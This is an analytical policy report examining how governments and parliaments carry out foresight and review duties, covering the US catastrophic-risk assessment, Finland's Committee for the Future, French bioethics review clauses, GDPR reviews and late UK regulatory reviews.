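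On November 13, 2024, the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. wrote in The Honest Broker's *Global Existential Risks* that the department had published the assessment two weeks earlier. That was about ten months after the deadline. The committees may have received a copy before the public did, which would make the delay shorter.

RAND covered artificial intelligence, asteroid and comet impacts, nuclear war, severe climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes, according to New Space Economy's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*. According to its abstract, which the bookseller Menrva Books reprints, the book estimates likelihood and consequences "where feasible", assesses whether each risk is likely to change in the next decade, and describes ways to reduce it. The Act includes that feasibility condition for individual threats but not for the cumulative 30-year estimate, so a list of six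 separate risks, some without figures, would not fully meet the requirement for that estimate.

The ten-year interval suits some of these threats much better than others. The risk from supervolcanoes is unlikely to change much by 2033, but a 2024 account of artificial intelligence will be badly out of date by then. A single schedule for all six was simple to write into law, and Congress could still order an earlier update on any of them.

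### New Zealand and Wales

New Zealand's Public Service Act 2020, as first passed, required the head of each department to produce a long-term insights briefing at least once every three years. Each briefing had to cover trends, risks and opportunities that might affect the country, with impartial analysis and policy options. The department had to consult the public twice, on the choice of subject and on a draft. A minister then had to present the briefing to Parliament, but department heads prepared it independently of ministers.

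The Ministry of Transport studied self-driving vehicles in its first briefing, and the Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment looked at blockchain and at companies with a social purpose. New Zealand's officials could compare options in the briefings but, like OTA's staff in their studies, couldn't recommend one. Unlike OTA's staff, they chose their own subjects, so they could raise matters that no politician wanted to discuss, which is valuable in a foresight duty. But a minister might receive a briefing on a question that he or she had no plans to decide, and the Act did not require the minister to reply.

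The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 requires the Welsh government to publish a future trends report within 12 months of each election to the Welsh Parliament. The report must predict likely trends in the country's economic, social, environmental and cultural well-being. The government published reports in 2017 and 2021, and another is due by May 2027, following the May 2026 election.

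Tying the report to elections gives a new government its evidence early in the term, before it has settled most of its plans. The Welsh Act also requires public services boards, which bring together councils, health boards and other local bodies, to take the latest report into account when they assess well-being in their areas. A board can meet this requirement by citing the report in a paragraph, without changing its plan. Still, the requirement gives officials in every part of Wales a reason to open the report, while the US outlook of 1976 had no such audience outside the federal government.

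### Which reports get used

GAO told Anderson in 1980 that a report arriving after the decision is of marginal use at best. Congress evidently considered this when it set the deadlines, since nearly 59 per cent of the 3,065 reporting requirements GAO counted fell due between November and April, when members were gathering information for the budget. The schedule was sensible, but it did little good when reports came six months late.

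The homeland security review has the clearest evidence of use, mostly within the department. Each year, the department's component agencies submit five-year spending plans and must show how any changes relate to the missions in the review, so a manager who wants more money has a reason to read it. The law requires the department to consult state agencies and private groups during the review, but those that GAO contacted said they generally do not use the finished document.

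Even this evidence is limited. GAO found internal rules directing staff to use the review, but those rules do not show that any programme gained or lost money because of it. The 2023 edition kept the five missions from 2010 and added a sixth, on crimes of exploitation and their victims. It may have given managers new vocabulary for requests they would have made anyway.

Congress can also withhold something an agency wants until the agency delivers a report. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of a 2017 spending law that made the State Department send a multi-year plan to the appropriations committees before it could commit certain funds for Central America. This gave the department a reason to be prompt. Neither the five-year outlook nor the catastrophic-risk assessment came with such a condition. However, this method rewards an agency for sending even a thin document, and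 a poor forecast can be harder to spot than a poor spending plan.

Linking a foresight report to the budget also tends to shorten its horizon. Budget staff plan for the next year or, in some departments, the next five, and have little use for an estimate of the risk of a pandemic by 2052. The catastrophic-risk Act tries to avoid this by linking its assessment to the government's disaster response plans. According to PolicyRisk, the link is an enhanced annex on catastrophic incidents, which the Act also requires. FEMA's planners have to write that annex whatever happens to the budget, and comparing its priorities with RAND's findings would show whether the assessment had influenced them.

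## Do permanent parliamentary bodies for the future do better?

Finland's parliamentary Committee for the Future, which has existed since 1993, has done better than most of the American arrangements at lasting and at producing the work expected of it, but its effect on decisions is modest or hard to see. The government must give parliament a report on the future in each electoral term, and the committee drafts parliament's reply. The committee has almost no part in making laws or budgets, which limits its influence but has also helped it survive.

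Permanent bodies of this sort take two main forms. One is an office of analysts that advises members, as OTA did for Congress. *Our foreign partners (6)*, an article by the Rathenau Instituut, a Dutch institute of this type, counts at least 22 others worldwide that advise parliaments and citizens on the effects of technology. The other form, which is rare, is a committee whose members study the future themselves. Koskimaa and Raunio (2020), in *Encouraging a longer time horizon*, called Finland's the only permanent parliamentary committee in Europe with a specific mandate to do so. The closest body they found was the Scotland Futures Forum, the Scottish Parliament's think tank, which dates from 2005 and includes both members and outside experts. The German Bundestag has appointed a 17-member advisory council on sustainable development since 2004.

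Other parliaments have set up bodies for the future this century, often modeled on Finland's. But *A More Future-Oriented Legislature* (Hanretty and Koskimaa, 2025) still describes the Finnish committee as the only genuinely institutionalized one, so most of what researchers know about such committees comes from one country.

### How the committee began

A severe recession caught Finland unprepared in the early 1990s, after the Soviet bloc collapsed. Two members of parliament with academic backgrounds, Eero Paloheimo of the Green League and Martti Tiuri of the conservative National Coalition, lobbied for regular government reports on the future and a committee to answer them. Parliament appointed a temporary committee in 1993. Its founders disagreed about what it should study, since Paloheimo, the first chairman, cared most about the environment and Tiuri, who chaired it from 1996 to 2003,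 about technology.

Opposition to the committee lasted throughout the 1990s. According to Tiuri, members with a legal background were especially hostile at first, because they thought a parliament should deal only with lawmaking. Others argued that the ordinary committees could consider the long term while examining bills, which is roughly what the US House had assumed in 1974 when it gave the duty to nearly all its committees. In December 1999 the Constitutional Law Committee voted 13 to 4 against making the new committee permanent. The full chamber made it permanent anyway, by 96 votes to 73.

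The parliament's standing orders establish the Finnish committee, much as the House rules establish the House duty, and a majority could abolish the committee by amending the orders. The legal form therefore doesn't explain why the committee has produced a steady stream of work and the House duty has not. A more important reason is probably that the Finns gave the job to 17 particular members with their own clerks, and tied it to a government report that arrives every term. The founders chose the report because it was official business, so the committee would have to deal with it, but too broad for any other committee to claim.

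### The report and the reply

The prime minister and cabinet choose the report's theme, and the Prime Minister's Office runs the drafting. Past themes include Finland's place in the world, an ageing population, carbon neutrality and the future of work. The committee talks to the office during drafting and usually starts its own studies of the subject. The report normally reaches parliament around the middle of the four-year term. The committee then questions dozens of experts, including more academics and fewer people from interest groups than other committees would call, and writes a reply about as long as the report.

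The reply ends with resolutions, which are demands on the government. Once the chamber approves them, the government must state in its annual reports what it has done about each. A resolution stays in force after an election, until the committee decides to end it. Few foresight duties in the United States have a similar mechanism, so a new Congress usually has to notice for itself that the executive has ignored an old duty.

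In the latest round, Prime Minister Petteri Orpo presented the first part of his government's report on October 21, 2025, according to the Parliament of Finland's *Punkt i protokollet PR 99/2025 rd* (2025), an extract from the chamber's minutes. The report contains four scenarios for 2045: cooperation, dominance by technology giants, rival blocs and breakdown. It also gives four possible paths for each of 14 uncertainties, such as the future of China or of migration. A list of "wild cards", or surprising events, includes the break-up of Russia, an ice age in Europe and the end of the World Wide Web. A separate background volume runs to almost 500 pages.

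The committee heard nearly 60 people. In the autumn it asked experts how good the report was, and in the spring of 2026 it held hearings on seven themes it had chosen, including the threats and opportunities of artificial intelligence. It replied in the Parliament of Finland's *Valiokunnan mietintö TuVM 1/2026 vp* (2026). Seven of the sixteen other committees that could comment did so. The Finance Committee, which handles the budget, did not comment.

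The experts praised the report as systematic and of high quality, but many told the committee that it was too general. It did not say how likely any of the scenarios was, or separate probable or unavoidable developments from unlikely ones that would matter a great deal. They said this made it hard for decision-makers to set priorities. The omission also makes it hard to tell whether Finland's governments have become better at looking ahead since the first report in 1993.

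The committee agreed with the experts. Its reply recommends assessing probabilities more systematically, and its chair, Anna Kontula, repeated the recommendation when she presented the reply to the chamber on May 27, 2026. But the recommendation is not among the eight demands that the chamber adopted that day, which the Parliament of Finland's *Eduskunnan kirjelmä EK 25/2026 vp* (2026) sets out. The government will have to account for its response to those demands, so it can more easily ignore this recommendation, which is the most useful criticism of the report.

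The first of the eight demands concerns timing, which has long been the weak point of the cycle. Koskimaa and Raunio found that the committee usually finished its reply at the end of the term, when the chamber was too busy to debate it much and the government had little time to act on its demands. The parliament has now told governments to keep producing two reports a term but to reverse their order. Officials would finish the broad analysis and scenarios about a year before an election. The report on a single theme would come at the start of the new term, early enough for the government to begin carrying out its own proposals.

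Orpo supported the change in the debate, according to the Parliament of Finland's *Punkt i protokollet PR 56/2026 rd* (2026). He said that a paper like this would have been very valuable when he led the talks to form his government, and that parties could also use it for their election programmes. In Wales the trends report may come up to a year after an election, when a new government has already published its programme or is well into writing it. The Finnish plan is probably better for influencing a coalition, because Finnish parties negotiate a detailed common programme before they take office. However, officials serving one government would write the background paper for the next.

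### Do the resolutions work?

Some do. The parliament's 2022 reply called for officials from the ministries to prepare the next report together. After an election, the new government prepared its report this way. Experts told the committee in 2026 that the government had followed the parliament's wishes on process well, and that ministries now update their list of trends between reports, so they don't have to start again after each election.

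The 2022 reply also demanded a wider public discussion of the issues in the report. The government responded with 40 dialogues with citizens, many of them with young people. This clearly met the demand, but the experts, who welcomed the dialogues, could not tell how they had influenced the scenarios or the conclusions.

Demands about policy are vaguer. Koskimaa and Raunio report that the abstract wording of many resolutions spreads responsibility over several ministries, which makes the resolutions hard to carry out or check. The May 2026 resolution on AI, for example, tells the government to raise its preparedness for the changes that AI will bring and to prepare for uncertainty and continuous crises in general. It names no ministry, product or date, so almost any government could claim to have complied.

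The last of the eight demands, that the government promote a law on responsibility between generations, could eventually produce something stronger. The committee has been pressing for such a law since 2024, and its vice-chair, Timo Harakka, says all the party groups on it are drafting a bill together. Experts had warned the committee that a loose framework law might be merely symbolic, and that leaving the interests of future people to a single authority or court could lead to a one-sided interpretation of those interests. Orpo said only that the idea was at least worth investigating and would need resources.

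### What the committee cannot do

The committee does not examine bills or the budget. It can give an opinion when another committee asks for one, but it has mostly seen this as a distraction. From 2000 to 2018 it issued 82 opinions, or 4.3 a year, and only one concerned a bill. The average for all committees was nearly 20 a year between 2009 and 2017. The committee's own rate rose to seven a year in 2016 to 2018, when it was trying to move closer to the parliament's everyday business.

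A parliamentary committee for the future could ask for more power. Koskimaa and Raunio discuss having such a committee comment routinely on the long-term effects of government bills. This could connect it more directly to parliamentary work, but would also make it more like a normal legislative committee, which the Finnish committee has deliberately tried to avoid. The Finnish members discuss even sensitive subjects such as globalization in a largely non-partisan way, and Koskimaa and Raunio liken their committee to an academic seminar. But a committee that avoids contested subjects to keep its good atmosphere may end up with nothing to say on the most important ones.

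In 2026, several ministries told the committee that they produce plenty of foresight material but do not systematically connect it to budgeting or decisions about savings, because financial planning still relies largely on past data. They also said that gathering information takes so much staff time that little is left for analysis. Foresight was best established where a ministry had made it part of a permanent routine, such as strategy or emergency planning. Managers at the US homeland security department read its four-yearly review for a similar reason.

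### Studies of technology

The committee may choose its own subjects, and it regards this freedom as one of its main strengths. Each new committee spends more than six months hearing experts and settling its programme. The members then divide the projects among themselves and use seminars, workshops and outside researchers. The committee has a research budget of about €70,000 a year and a permanent science adviser in addition to its clerks. With these resources it produced 76 publications between 2000 and 2018, over a third of them well over 100 pages long, on subjects ranging from gene technology to local democracy. In 2013 it used an online platform to collect citizens' ideas for a law on off-road traffic, an unusual experiment for a parliamentary committee. Some colleagues have ridiculed the committee's more extravagant initiatives.

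The committee's surveys of emerging technology come closest to a record that can be checked. In 2013 it commissioned an assessment of 100 technologies, which ranked open data and big data as potentially the most influential. When it repeated the exercise in 2018, neural networks and deep learning, the techniques behind today's AI, were at the top. The first survey had therefore underrated the technology that mattered most, and by the time of the second, companies were already using it widely. That is a mediocre result, but few foresight bodies repeat an exercise in a way that makes such errors visible.

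A 2025 study of humanoid robots includes a forecast that robots able to talk with people and learn by themselves will begin spreading outside manufacturing within 5 to 10 years. Anyone can check this between 2030 and 2035, though the forecast would be better with a probability and a definition of "spreading".

Both the hearings and the latest survey covered advanced AI. In one expert's scenario for 2035, software agents write, test and improve computer code, partly without direct human control, and systems that provide services are in a race with systems that attack them. Experts also asked who is liable for an agent's decisions, and warned that if many sectors depended on one supplier, a single fault could stop hundreds of processes at once. The new survey, *Societal transformations 2026* (Björkroth, Linturi and colleagues, 2026), covers 100 technologies up to 2045 and is the first that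 the committee's researchers have carried out with the help of AI. The committee expects worldwide broadband, groups of cooperating AI agents, and trustworthy AI systems to do the most to change how the economy creates value. In its reply, the committee notes that AI capabilities now change from month to month. A report once a term, or a survey every few years, will have trouble keeping up.

### Has it changed anything?

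The committee's official entry in EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*, a European comparison of technology assessment bodies, lists "having and using visionary power" as the committee's most important impact. Researchers and some insiders are more sceptical.

Koskimaa and Raunio conducted 14 interviews with members, chairs and senior officials in 2019. Interviewees named committee reports whose ideas had later appeared in government programmes, including ones on welfare reform, digital education and population. They also said that very good reports sometimes have no effect, or have one only years later. Ministries probably read the reports more than the parliament does, since few members have time for long studies unrelated to a current bill. Nearly all the interviewees worked in the parliament, and six had sat on the committee or chaired it, so their accounts are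 likely to be generous. Even so, Koskimaa and Raunio conclude that the committee has mostly indirect influence and can be seen as a "harmless sideshow".

The strongest claim for the committee is that it influenced future prime ministers. Four of the six appointed between 2000 and the time of the study had been members. Jyrki Katainen chaired it from 2003 to 2007 and kept the post after he became leader of his party. He later said his two terms on the committee had significantly affected his political priorities. Juha Sipilä, a member from 2011 to 2014, became prime minister in 2015 and started policies on themes he had worked on in the committee.

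About one member of parliament in twelve sits on the committee at any time, so four out of six is far more than chance would produce. But parties don't assign seats at random, and ambitious newcomers may end up there because the more powerful committees are full. They might have become prime minister anyway. Katainen's testimony and Sipilä's policies are better evidence than the count, and they suggest that a committee without power can still matter if its members gain power later. That influence is unreliable, because nobody can know in advance which members will gain power.

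Hanretty and Koskimaa measured the committee's effect on ordinary members by estimating how much each one talked about the future in chamber speeches before, during and after serving on it. Comparing the same people over time deals with the objection that the committee attracts members who already care about the long term. Members spoke roughly one more future-focused sentence in every 300 while on the committee. It would take perhaps seven or eight five-minute speeches to reach 300 sentences, so a listener would not notice the difference.

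The effect is statistically significant but modest. It may overstate any change in members' outlook, because committee members are the most likely to speak when the chamber debates the future report. But speeches might not reflect what members do in other committees or in their party groups, where Koskimaa and Raunio expected most of the influence.

Members do not always treat the committee as a priority. Oxford Martin School's *Resources are scant, but with the right tools we can tackle short-termism*, written from inside the committee, acknowledges that some colleagues see it as "second tier" and that most Finns know nothing of its work. Only four of the 17 members were present for the roll call on February 25, 2026, when the future report was on the agenda, according to the Parliament of Finland's *Pöytäkirja TuVP 6/2026 vp* (2026). That was too few for a quorum, though others arrived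 later and the meeting went on. Ten members answered the roll call at a later meeting on the draft reply, which was still too few. Finnish members sit on several committees whose meetings can clash, so attendance at two meetings is weak evidence without figures for the other committees. But it is consistent with most members approving of the committee and few making it their priority.

### Why it has lasted

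Two American bodies from earlier in this history, OTA and the Congressional Clearinghouse on the Future, are useful comparisons because both looked ahead for legislators and both closed within two years of the Finnish committee's founding.

| | Finland's committee | OTA | Clearinghouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Four clerks, an adviser and about €70,000 a year for research | About $22 million a year at the end | A few staff, partly on donations and grants |
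| Power to delay a bill | None | None | None |
| Members' part in the work | 17 members choose the subjects and run the projects | A board of 12 approved studies that staff wrote | Members attended voluntarily |
| Party balance | Seats in proportion to party strength | Board split equally between the parties | No fixed balance |
| Basis | Standing orders | Statute | None in the rules that created the duty |
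| Outcome | Permanent since 2000 | Closed in 1995 | Dissolved in 1994 |

None of the three could hold up a bill, so a lack of legislative power does not by itself explain why only the Finnish committee survived, though it may have helped. Koskimaa and Raunio argue that nobody has a reason to abolish the committee because it threatens no other committee, party or member, and that few politicians would want to say publicly that the future is unimportant. OTA had no more formal power, but it published detailed findings on subjects such as missile defence, where one side was bound to dislike them. A body that told politicians plainly which policies would fail might be more useful than the Finnish committee but not last as long.

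Cost is the most obvious difference between the Finnish committee and OTA. The Finnish parliament would save very little by closing its committee, since the clerks would presumably move to other work. But low cost cannot be enough to protect such a body, because the Clearinghouse was cheap too. The Clearinghouse depended on outside money and on rules for members' groups that the House could change without mentioning the future. The Finnish committee has the same size and formal standing as most other committees, and the parties have to fill its seats after every election, so ending it would take a deliberate decision.

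The effect of party balance is harder to judge. OTA's board was more evenly divided than the Finnish committee is, but that did not save the office. In Finland, the committee's members, 17 each term, do the work themselves, and those who leave for other committees or the cabinet keep some loyalty to it. Over three decades, this has produced a large group of politicians who know what the committee does, including several of the most powerful in the country. By contrast, only 31 senators and representatives served on OTA's board in more than 20 years.

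Foreign admiration also gives Finnish members a reason to keep the committee, whether or not they read its reports. Harakka told the chamber in May 2026 that when he travels abroad, people take more interest in his being vice-chair of the committee than in any of his other titles.

With only three cases, one of which survived, in countries with very different parliaments, it is not possible to say how much each of these factors mattered. The Finnish committee also began with advantages that would be hard to copy. Its founders proposed it during an unexpected economic shock, when the government had just started sending parliament reports in a form that a new committee could answer. Even so, 73 members voted against keeping it.

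## Do laws that set a date for their own review keep to it?

Laws that set a date for their own review usually miss it. France's bioethics laws have included review deadlines since 1994, and parliament has missed all three that can be checked, by roughly two to five years. Deadlines for writing a report are easier to meet, and the European Commission delivered its first two reviews of the EU's data protection law within about two months of the due dates. Even so, British government departments complete fewer than 40 per cent of their compulsory reviews of regulations on time. An expiry date puts more pressure on a legislature than a review date does, but legislators can extend the law quickly without reviewing it.

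### Why legislators set a date

Legislators who regulate a new technology expect their law to go out of date, and often can't agree on what it should say. A review clause lets them pass something now and promise the losing side another hearing. Olivier Véran, then France's health minister, told deputies that through its bioethics laws the country "makes an appointment with its future" (Assemblée nationale, *Première séance du lundi 07 juin 2021*, 2021). In *Les lois françaises de bioéthique*, Thouvenin (2019) traces these laws to the ideas that the rules should adapt regularly to new uses of research and that the widest possible range of opinion should have a say.

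Suppose Congress licensed driverless trucks in 2026. It could order itself to re-examine the law by 2031, order the Secretary of Transportation to review it and report by then, or let the licences lapse in 2031 unless it renewed them. A later Congress could ignore or change the first requirement. If the Secretary's report were late, a committee could question the Secretary about it. Under the third option, the truck companies would lose their licences if Congress did nothing.

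Canadian law has examples of the first two. The Parliament of Canada's *Bill C-36*, an anti-terrorism bill from 2001, required a parliamentary committee to review the act within three years and to report within another year, or within whatever further time parliament allowed. The railway safety law printed by Justice Canada (2013) requires the minister to appoint reviewers within five years and to put their report before both chambers soon after receiving it. Only *Bill C-36* allows the deadline to be extended.

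### France's three missed dates

Only one of the three bioethics laws France adopted in 1994 had a review date. It covered organ donation, assisted reproduction, prenatal diagnosis and related medical practices, and required a re-examination within five years, with an evaluation by the parliament's technology assessment office. Another of the laws covered researchers' use of named patients' health data. According to Thouvenin, that subject soon stopped getting attention, which is some evidence that the review date kept attention on the subjects of the law that had one.

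| Law | Review due | Government's bill | Revised law | Delay to revised law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 1994 | 1999 | June 20, 2001 | August 6, 2004 | About 5 years |
| August 6, 2004 | August 2009 | Late 2010 | July 7, 2011 | 1 year 11 months |
| July 7, 2011 | July 2018 | July 24, 2019 | August 2, 2021 | Just over 3 years |

The last column is a strict measure, because the clauses required parliament to examine the law, which it could have done without changing anything. If we count only until the government's bill arrived, the delays shrink to about two years, a little over one year, and one year. On the most generous reading, the third review was nearly on time, since a parliamentary fact-finding mission began hearings on July 19, 2018, less than two weeks after the deadline.

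The review dates did prompt experts to start work. The government told a deputy, in an answer published by the Assemblée nationale, that in 1999 it had asked the Conseil d'État, its legal adviser, how the law should change. It told another deputy that preparations had been under way for more than a year. But no bill appeared until June 2001. Thouvenin attributes the delay to the government's fear of another stormy debate about embryos. The 1994 laws had taken more than two years to get through parliament, so ministers had good reason to put off revising them.

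Scottish researchers cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, and American researchers isolated the first human embryonic stem cells in 1998. These cells might one day be used to repair damaged organs, but extracting them destroys the embryo, and French law allowed only "studies" that did no harm to an embryo. The 2004 law kept the ban but allowed exceptions for five years, for research on embryos that couples no longer needed for having children. It came six years after the stem cells were isolated and five years after the review was due.

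The second round led the government to doubt the value of fixed review dates, and its bill of late 2010 had none. In its reply to the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 96882*, published in May 2011, it argued that science can speed up suddenly while society needs time to accept some changes, so a fixed date could be too late for some subjects and pointless for others. It preferred annual monitoring. In *Amendement n° 154*, Brindeau (2011) asked to restore the five-year clause, arguing that regular review allows the law to evolve. The final law set a maximum of seven years before the next review and required a public debate before any reform.

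The government's argument gained some support in August 2013, when parliament passed a separate law authorizing research on embryos and their stem cells under certain conditions. This issue had dominated the 2011 debate, and parliament changed the rule five years before the next review was due, without a deadline forcing it to. But annual monitoring would not have obliged anyone to reopen subjects that lacked such determined supporters.

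In 2018 the preparations were much better. The national ethics committee opened the public debate in January, six months before the deadline, and by the autumn the committee, the Conseil d'État, the biomedicine agency and the parliamentary office had all published their findings. The government's spokesman promised a bill by the end of the year, but it did not reach the cabinet until July 24, 2019, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *La loi de bioéthique sur les rails*. The pandemic then slowed its passage, and deputies approved the final text on June 29, 2021, by 326 votes to 115. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Le Parlement adopte définitivement la loi de bioéthique* reports that this was their seventh vote on the bill, after some 500 hours of debate.

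By then researchers had been using CRISPR-Cas9, a cheap and precise gene-editing tool, for about nine years, since 2012, the year after the previous general revision. *The French bioethics reform* describes the 2021 law as a considerable loosening of the rules on embryos and stem cells in light of such innovations. The delay also affected patients. The 2011 law had limited assisted reproduction to opposite-sex couples, so single women and female couples had to go abroad for it until the 2021 law gave them access.

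The evaluation of the 2021 law also appears to have been late. The parliamentary office had to complete it within four years, by August 2025, but apparently did so in the parliamentary session that began that October, with a 400-page report and 80 recommendations, according to a record of the meeting from the Assemblée nationale. If so, the report was only months late and will be available in good time for the next debate.

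### The EU's data protection reports

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 25, 2018. Its Article 97 required the European Commission, the EU's executive, to report on the law by May 25, 2020, and every four years after that. The Commission must also propose amendments if necessary, taking account of developments in information technology. It published the first report on June 24, 2020, 30 days late, and the second on July 25, 2024, 61 days late.

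In its first report on the GDPR, the Commission said it was too early for firm conclusions and proposed no changes to the law, but it called on national authorities to handle cross-border complaints more efficiently. In July 2023 it proposed a separate regulation on the procedure for those cases, which the European Parliament and the member states adopted in late 2025. This is the clearest change to follow from a review, and it came more than five years after the report. The Commission also proposed changes to the GDPR itself in 2025, but these came more from a general campaign to cut red tape than from the reviews.

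The Commission was far more punctual than the French parliament, mostly because it had less to do. It could publish a report without a majority and say that the law was broadly working, whereas a French government had to devote months of parliamentary time to a subject that divided its own supporters. The Commission had also proposed the GDPR, so it was not a neutral judge. Four years is also a long interval in computing. ChatGPT came out between the two reports, 20 months before the second. The review article in the EU's AI Act also puts duties on the Commission.

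### Counting late reviews in Britain and Canada

Since 2015 a British statute has required ministers to include review clauses in many regulations, and the department responsible must then publish a "post-implementation review", usually within five years. The Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC), an independent body that checks the evidence behind regulations, found in 2021 that only 40 per cent of these reviews were on time (RPC, 2025). *Defra improves performance on post implementation reviews but other departments lag behind* (RPC, 2025) reports that the figure was still below 40 per cent.

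Reviews were not obviously rarer before the statute required them. In a sample of regulations from 2005, the National Audit Office found that four years later 46 per cent had had no evaluation of any kind and 29 per cent had had a full review (UK Parliament's *What happened next?*). In 2022 a House of Lords committee reported that nearly half of the instruments had not had the review that the law by then required. It partly blamed the lack of a central authority to enforce the rule (UK Parliament's *Why the government's impact assessment system is failing Parliament and the public*). The samples differ, so the two figures can't prove that the legal duty had no effect, but they show no sign of a large one.

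Publicity seems to have done more, at least at first. In April 2025 the RPC published a league table of 85 overdue reviews, more than 40 per cent of them owed by the Department for Transport, and asked the worst departments for commitments. The number had fallen to 47 by December, but it was still 47 in May 2026 because new reviews had become overdue while departments made little progress on the old ones, according to the RPC's *Progress stalls on post-implementation reviews* (2026). The transport department had missed its own deadline of June 2025 and offered no new one, and the energy department had missed two deadlines.

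The environment department did much better, cutting its backlog of overdue reviews from 56 in March 2023 to one by December 2025. According to the UK government's response to a critical report by the environmental watchdog, the department gave each overdue review its own deadline, set up a digital tracking tool and paid outside lawyers to check that it had found all its obligations. Any department could have copied these steps. The watchdog's report may have helped because it covered only environmental laws, which made the department's delays more visible than they would have been in a table of many departments.

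The official list, *Post-implementation reviews outstanding across government 2015 to 2026* (2026), includes overdue reviews of the rules on novel foods and on telecoms equipment. It gives no due dates, so readers cannot tell from it whether a review is a month or several years late.

The evidence from Canada comes from individual cases. A 2019 amendment to its access-to-information law required two reviews, one by the government and one by parliament. The government started its review in 2020. The information commissioner later told a committee that she was unsure whether parliament's review had begun, unless that meeting was part of it, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca. A member of parliament, also quoted on openparliament.ca, said from memory that a mandatory five-year review had taken between seven and 12 years to happen. He thought committees would always have other priorities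 if missing the deadline had no consequences.

Sometimes nobody is clearly responsible for a review. A review of Canada's 2016 assisted dying law came due in mid-2020, when parliament had limited its sittings because of the pandemic. Mazereeuw (2020) reported in *No signs of life for legally mandated review of assisted dying law* that it was unclear who would be accountable if the review never started. Deadlines can also be missed when the law names a minister. Canada's law protecting public servants who report wrongdoing required the president of the Treasury Board to order an independent review after five years. That deadline passed in 2012 "in silence", according to Forward (2026) in *Establishing a Procedural Safeguard for Mandatory Statutory Reviews*, a letter from a campaign group for whistleblowers. Forward wants the Speaker to send overdue reviews to a committee automatically.

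### Does an expiry date work better?

The French law of 2004 set both a review date and an expiry date. Parliament had to re-examine the whole law within five years, and the exceptions for embryo research would also end after five years. The second period started later, with the detailed rules of February 2006, and ended in February 2011. Parliament missed the review date by 23 months and the expiry date by five months.

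Thouvenin thinks the expiry of the exceptions shaped the entire re-examination, and the dates fit this view. Brindeau's amendment to the new bill is dated February 4, 2011, so deputies were working on the bill in the month the exceptions ended. They still finished late, and for the five months until July there was presumably no legal way to approve a new research project. Because the ban returned when the exceptions expired, researchers and a government that wanted their work to continue had a reason to hurry, while opponents of the research could wait. If the ban itself had been due to expire, the pressure would have been on the opponents.

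The expiry date drew attention away from the rest of the law. Thouvenin describes the other changes of 2011 as marginal. They included organ swaps between pairs of donors and patients, a duty to warn relatives about a serious genetic disease, and limits on the uses of brain scans. The 2011 law also made the exceptions permanent, which removed the pressure of an expiry date, and the next general revision came three years late. This is only one case, though, and embryo research would have attracted more attention than organ swaps even without an expiry date.

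An expiry date has little force if nothing stops when it passes, as with the programmes that Congress keeps funding after their authorizations lapse. Expiry has more force over surveillance powers. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets American agencies collect foreigners' messages from American companies, was due to expire at the end of 2023. Congress first extended it to April 2024 through a short provision in a defence bill, without reviewing it. That April the House held a real debate, in which a proposal to require warrants for searching Americans' messages failed on a tie, 212 to 212. Congress then renewed the power for only two years, to April 2026.

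## Why do foresight duties go unmet?

Foresight duties go unmet mostly because the people who owe them seldom gain anything by meeting them or lose anything by missing them. Vague wording partly explains why the 1974 House rule failed, but agencies and legislatures are also late in meeting duties that name a product and a date. Having fewer staff since 1995 makes forecasting harder for Congress now, but there is little sign that committees did any in the ten years before the cuts either. Distrust of advice helps explain why Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), but not why reports arrive late. One can also reasonably argue that some of the neglect does little harm.

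### Rules that only the House can enforce

The US Constitution (Article I, section 5) lets each chamber determine the rules of its proceedings. The leading case on this power concerned an 1890 bill that taxed worsted cloth as if it were woollen. The House voted 138 to 0 for the bill, but 189 members did not vote, and the House needed a majority present to do business. Under a new House rule, the Speaker counted 74 members who were in the hall but had kept silent, bringing the total to 212, enough for a quorum. Importers argued that the bill had never legally passed.

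In *United States v. Ballin* (1892), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a House quorum rule. Justice Brewer wrote that a chamber may not ignore the Constitution or violate fundamental rights through its rules, and that its methods must bear a reasonable relation to their purpose. Within those limits, its power to make rules is continuous and "beyond the challenge of any other body or tribunal". The House could therefore delete the foresight provision at any time.

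In *Ballin*, the House had followed its quorum rule, so the case doesn't directly settle what a court would do about a rule that the House keeps on its books but ignores. Lawyers generally think a court would do nothing. *Interpreting by the Rules*, a Texas Law Review article, argues that the Constitution bars judges from enforcing chamber rules against Congress, and that these rules are guidelines that must give way to politics. A Heritage Foundation essay adds that members who lose a vote have not suffered an injury that courts recognize, and that courts usually avoid questions the Constitution assigns to another branch. A member who thinks a committee has neglected its forecasting can complain only to the House, where the majority party decides.

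Putting the duty in a statute would do little to change this. Congress sometimes writes its own procedures into law, and Aaron-Andrew Bruhl's *Using Statutes To Set Legislative Rules* (2003) examines whether that entrenches them against later chambers. The statutes often disclaim this effect. The Congressional Budget Act of 1974, for example, describes its procedural parts as an exercise of each chamber's rulemaking power and recognizes either chamber's right to change them at any time.

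### A date that Congress usually misses

Congress drafted the Budget Act far more carefully than the House drafted the foresight provision it adopted that same year. The Act requires the two chambers to agree by April 15 on a budget resolution, a plan for total revenue and spending that guides later spending bills and does not go to the president. Each chamber has a budget committee to write the resolution, and the Congressional Budget Office supplies the analysis. The House rule on forecasting assigns responsibility only in very general terms, and it has no required product, deadline or professional staff.

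Congress usually misses the date anyway. It adopted the resolution late or not at all in 45 of the 51 fiscal years up to 2026, according to the Pew Research Center's *Congress has long struggled to pass spending bills on time*. The delay averaged almost 36 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Budget Resolutions* (2015). Congress failed to pass any resolution, even a late one, in only one year before 2000 but in seven of the next 15 years, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Lawmakers miss budget deadline*.

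In 2026, the House Budget Committee approved its budget resolution on July 16, three months after the deadline (Roll Call, *Budget resolution faces dicey House vote after committee approval*, 2026). Three weeks later, Senate Republicans put off the budget until the fall (Roll Call, *Republicans punt budget for reconciliation package into the fall*, 2026).

Brookings' *Keeping up with the congressional budget process* contrasts this date with deadlines that have consequences. If Congress and the president fail to agree on at least a temporary spending bill, part of the government shuts down. Even so, in 13 of the 15 fiscal years up to 2026, Congress did not pass a single regular spending bill by the October 1 deadline, and it relied mostly on stopgap laws that extended the old funding. It did much the same when surveillance powers were due to expire in 2023. A penalty for missing a deadline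 makes legislators act, but they tend to do only what is needed to avoid the penalty.

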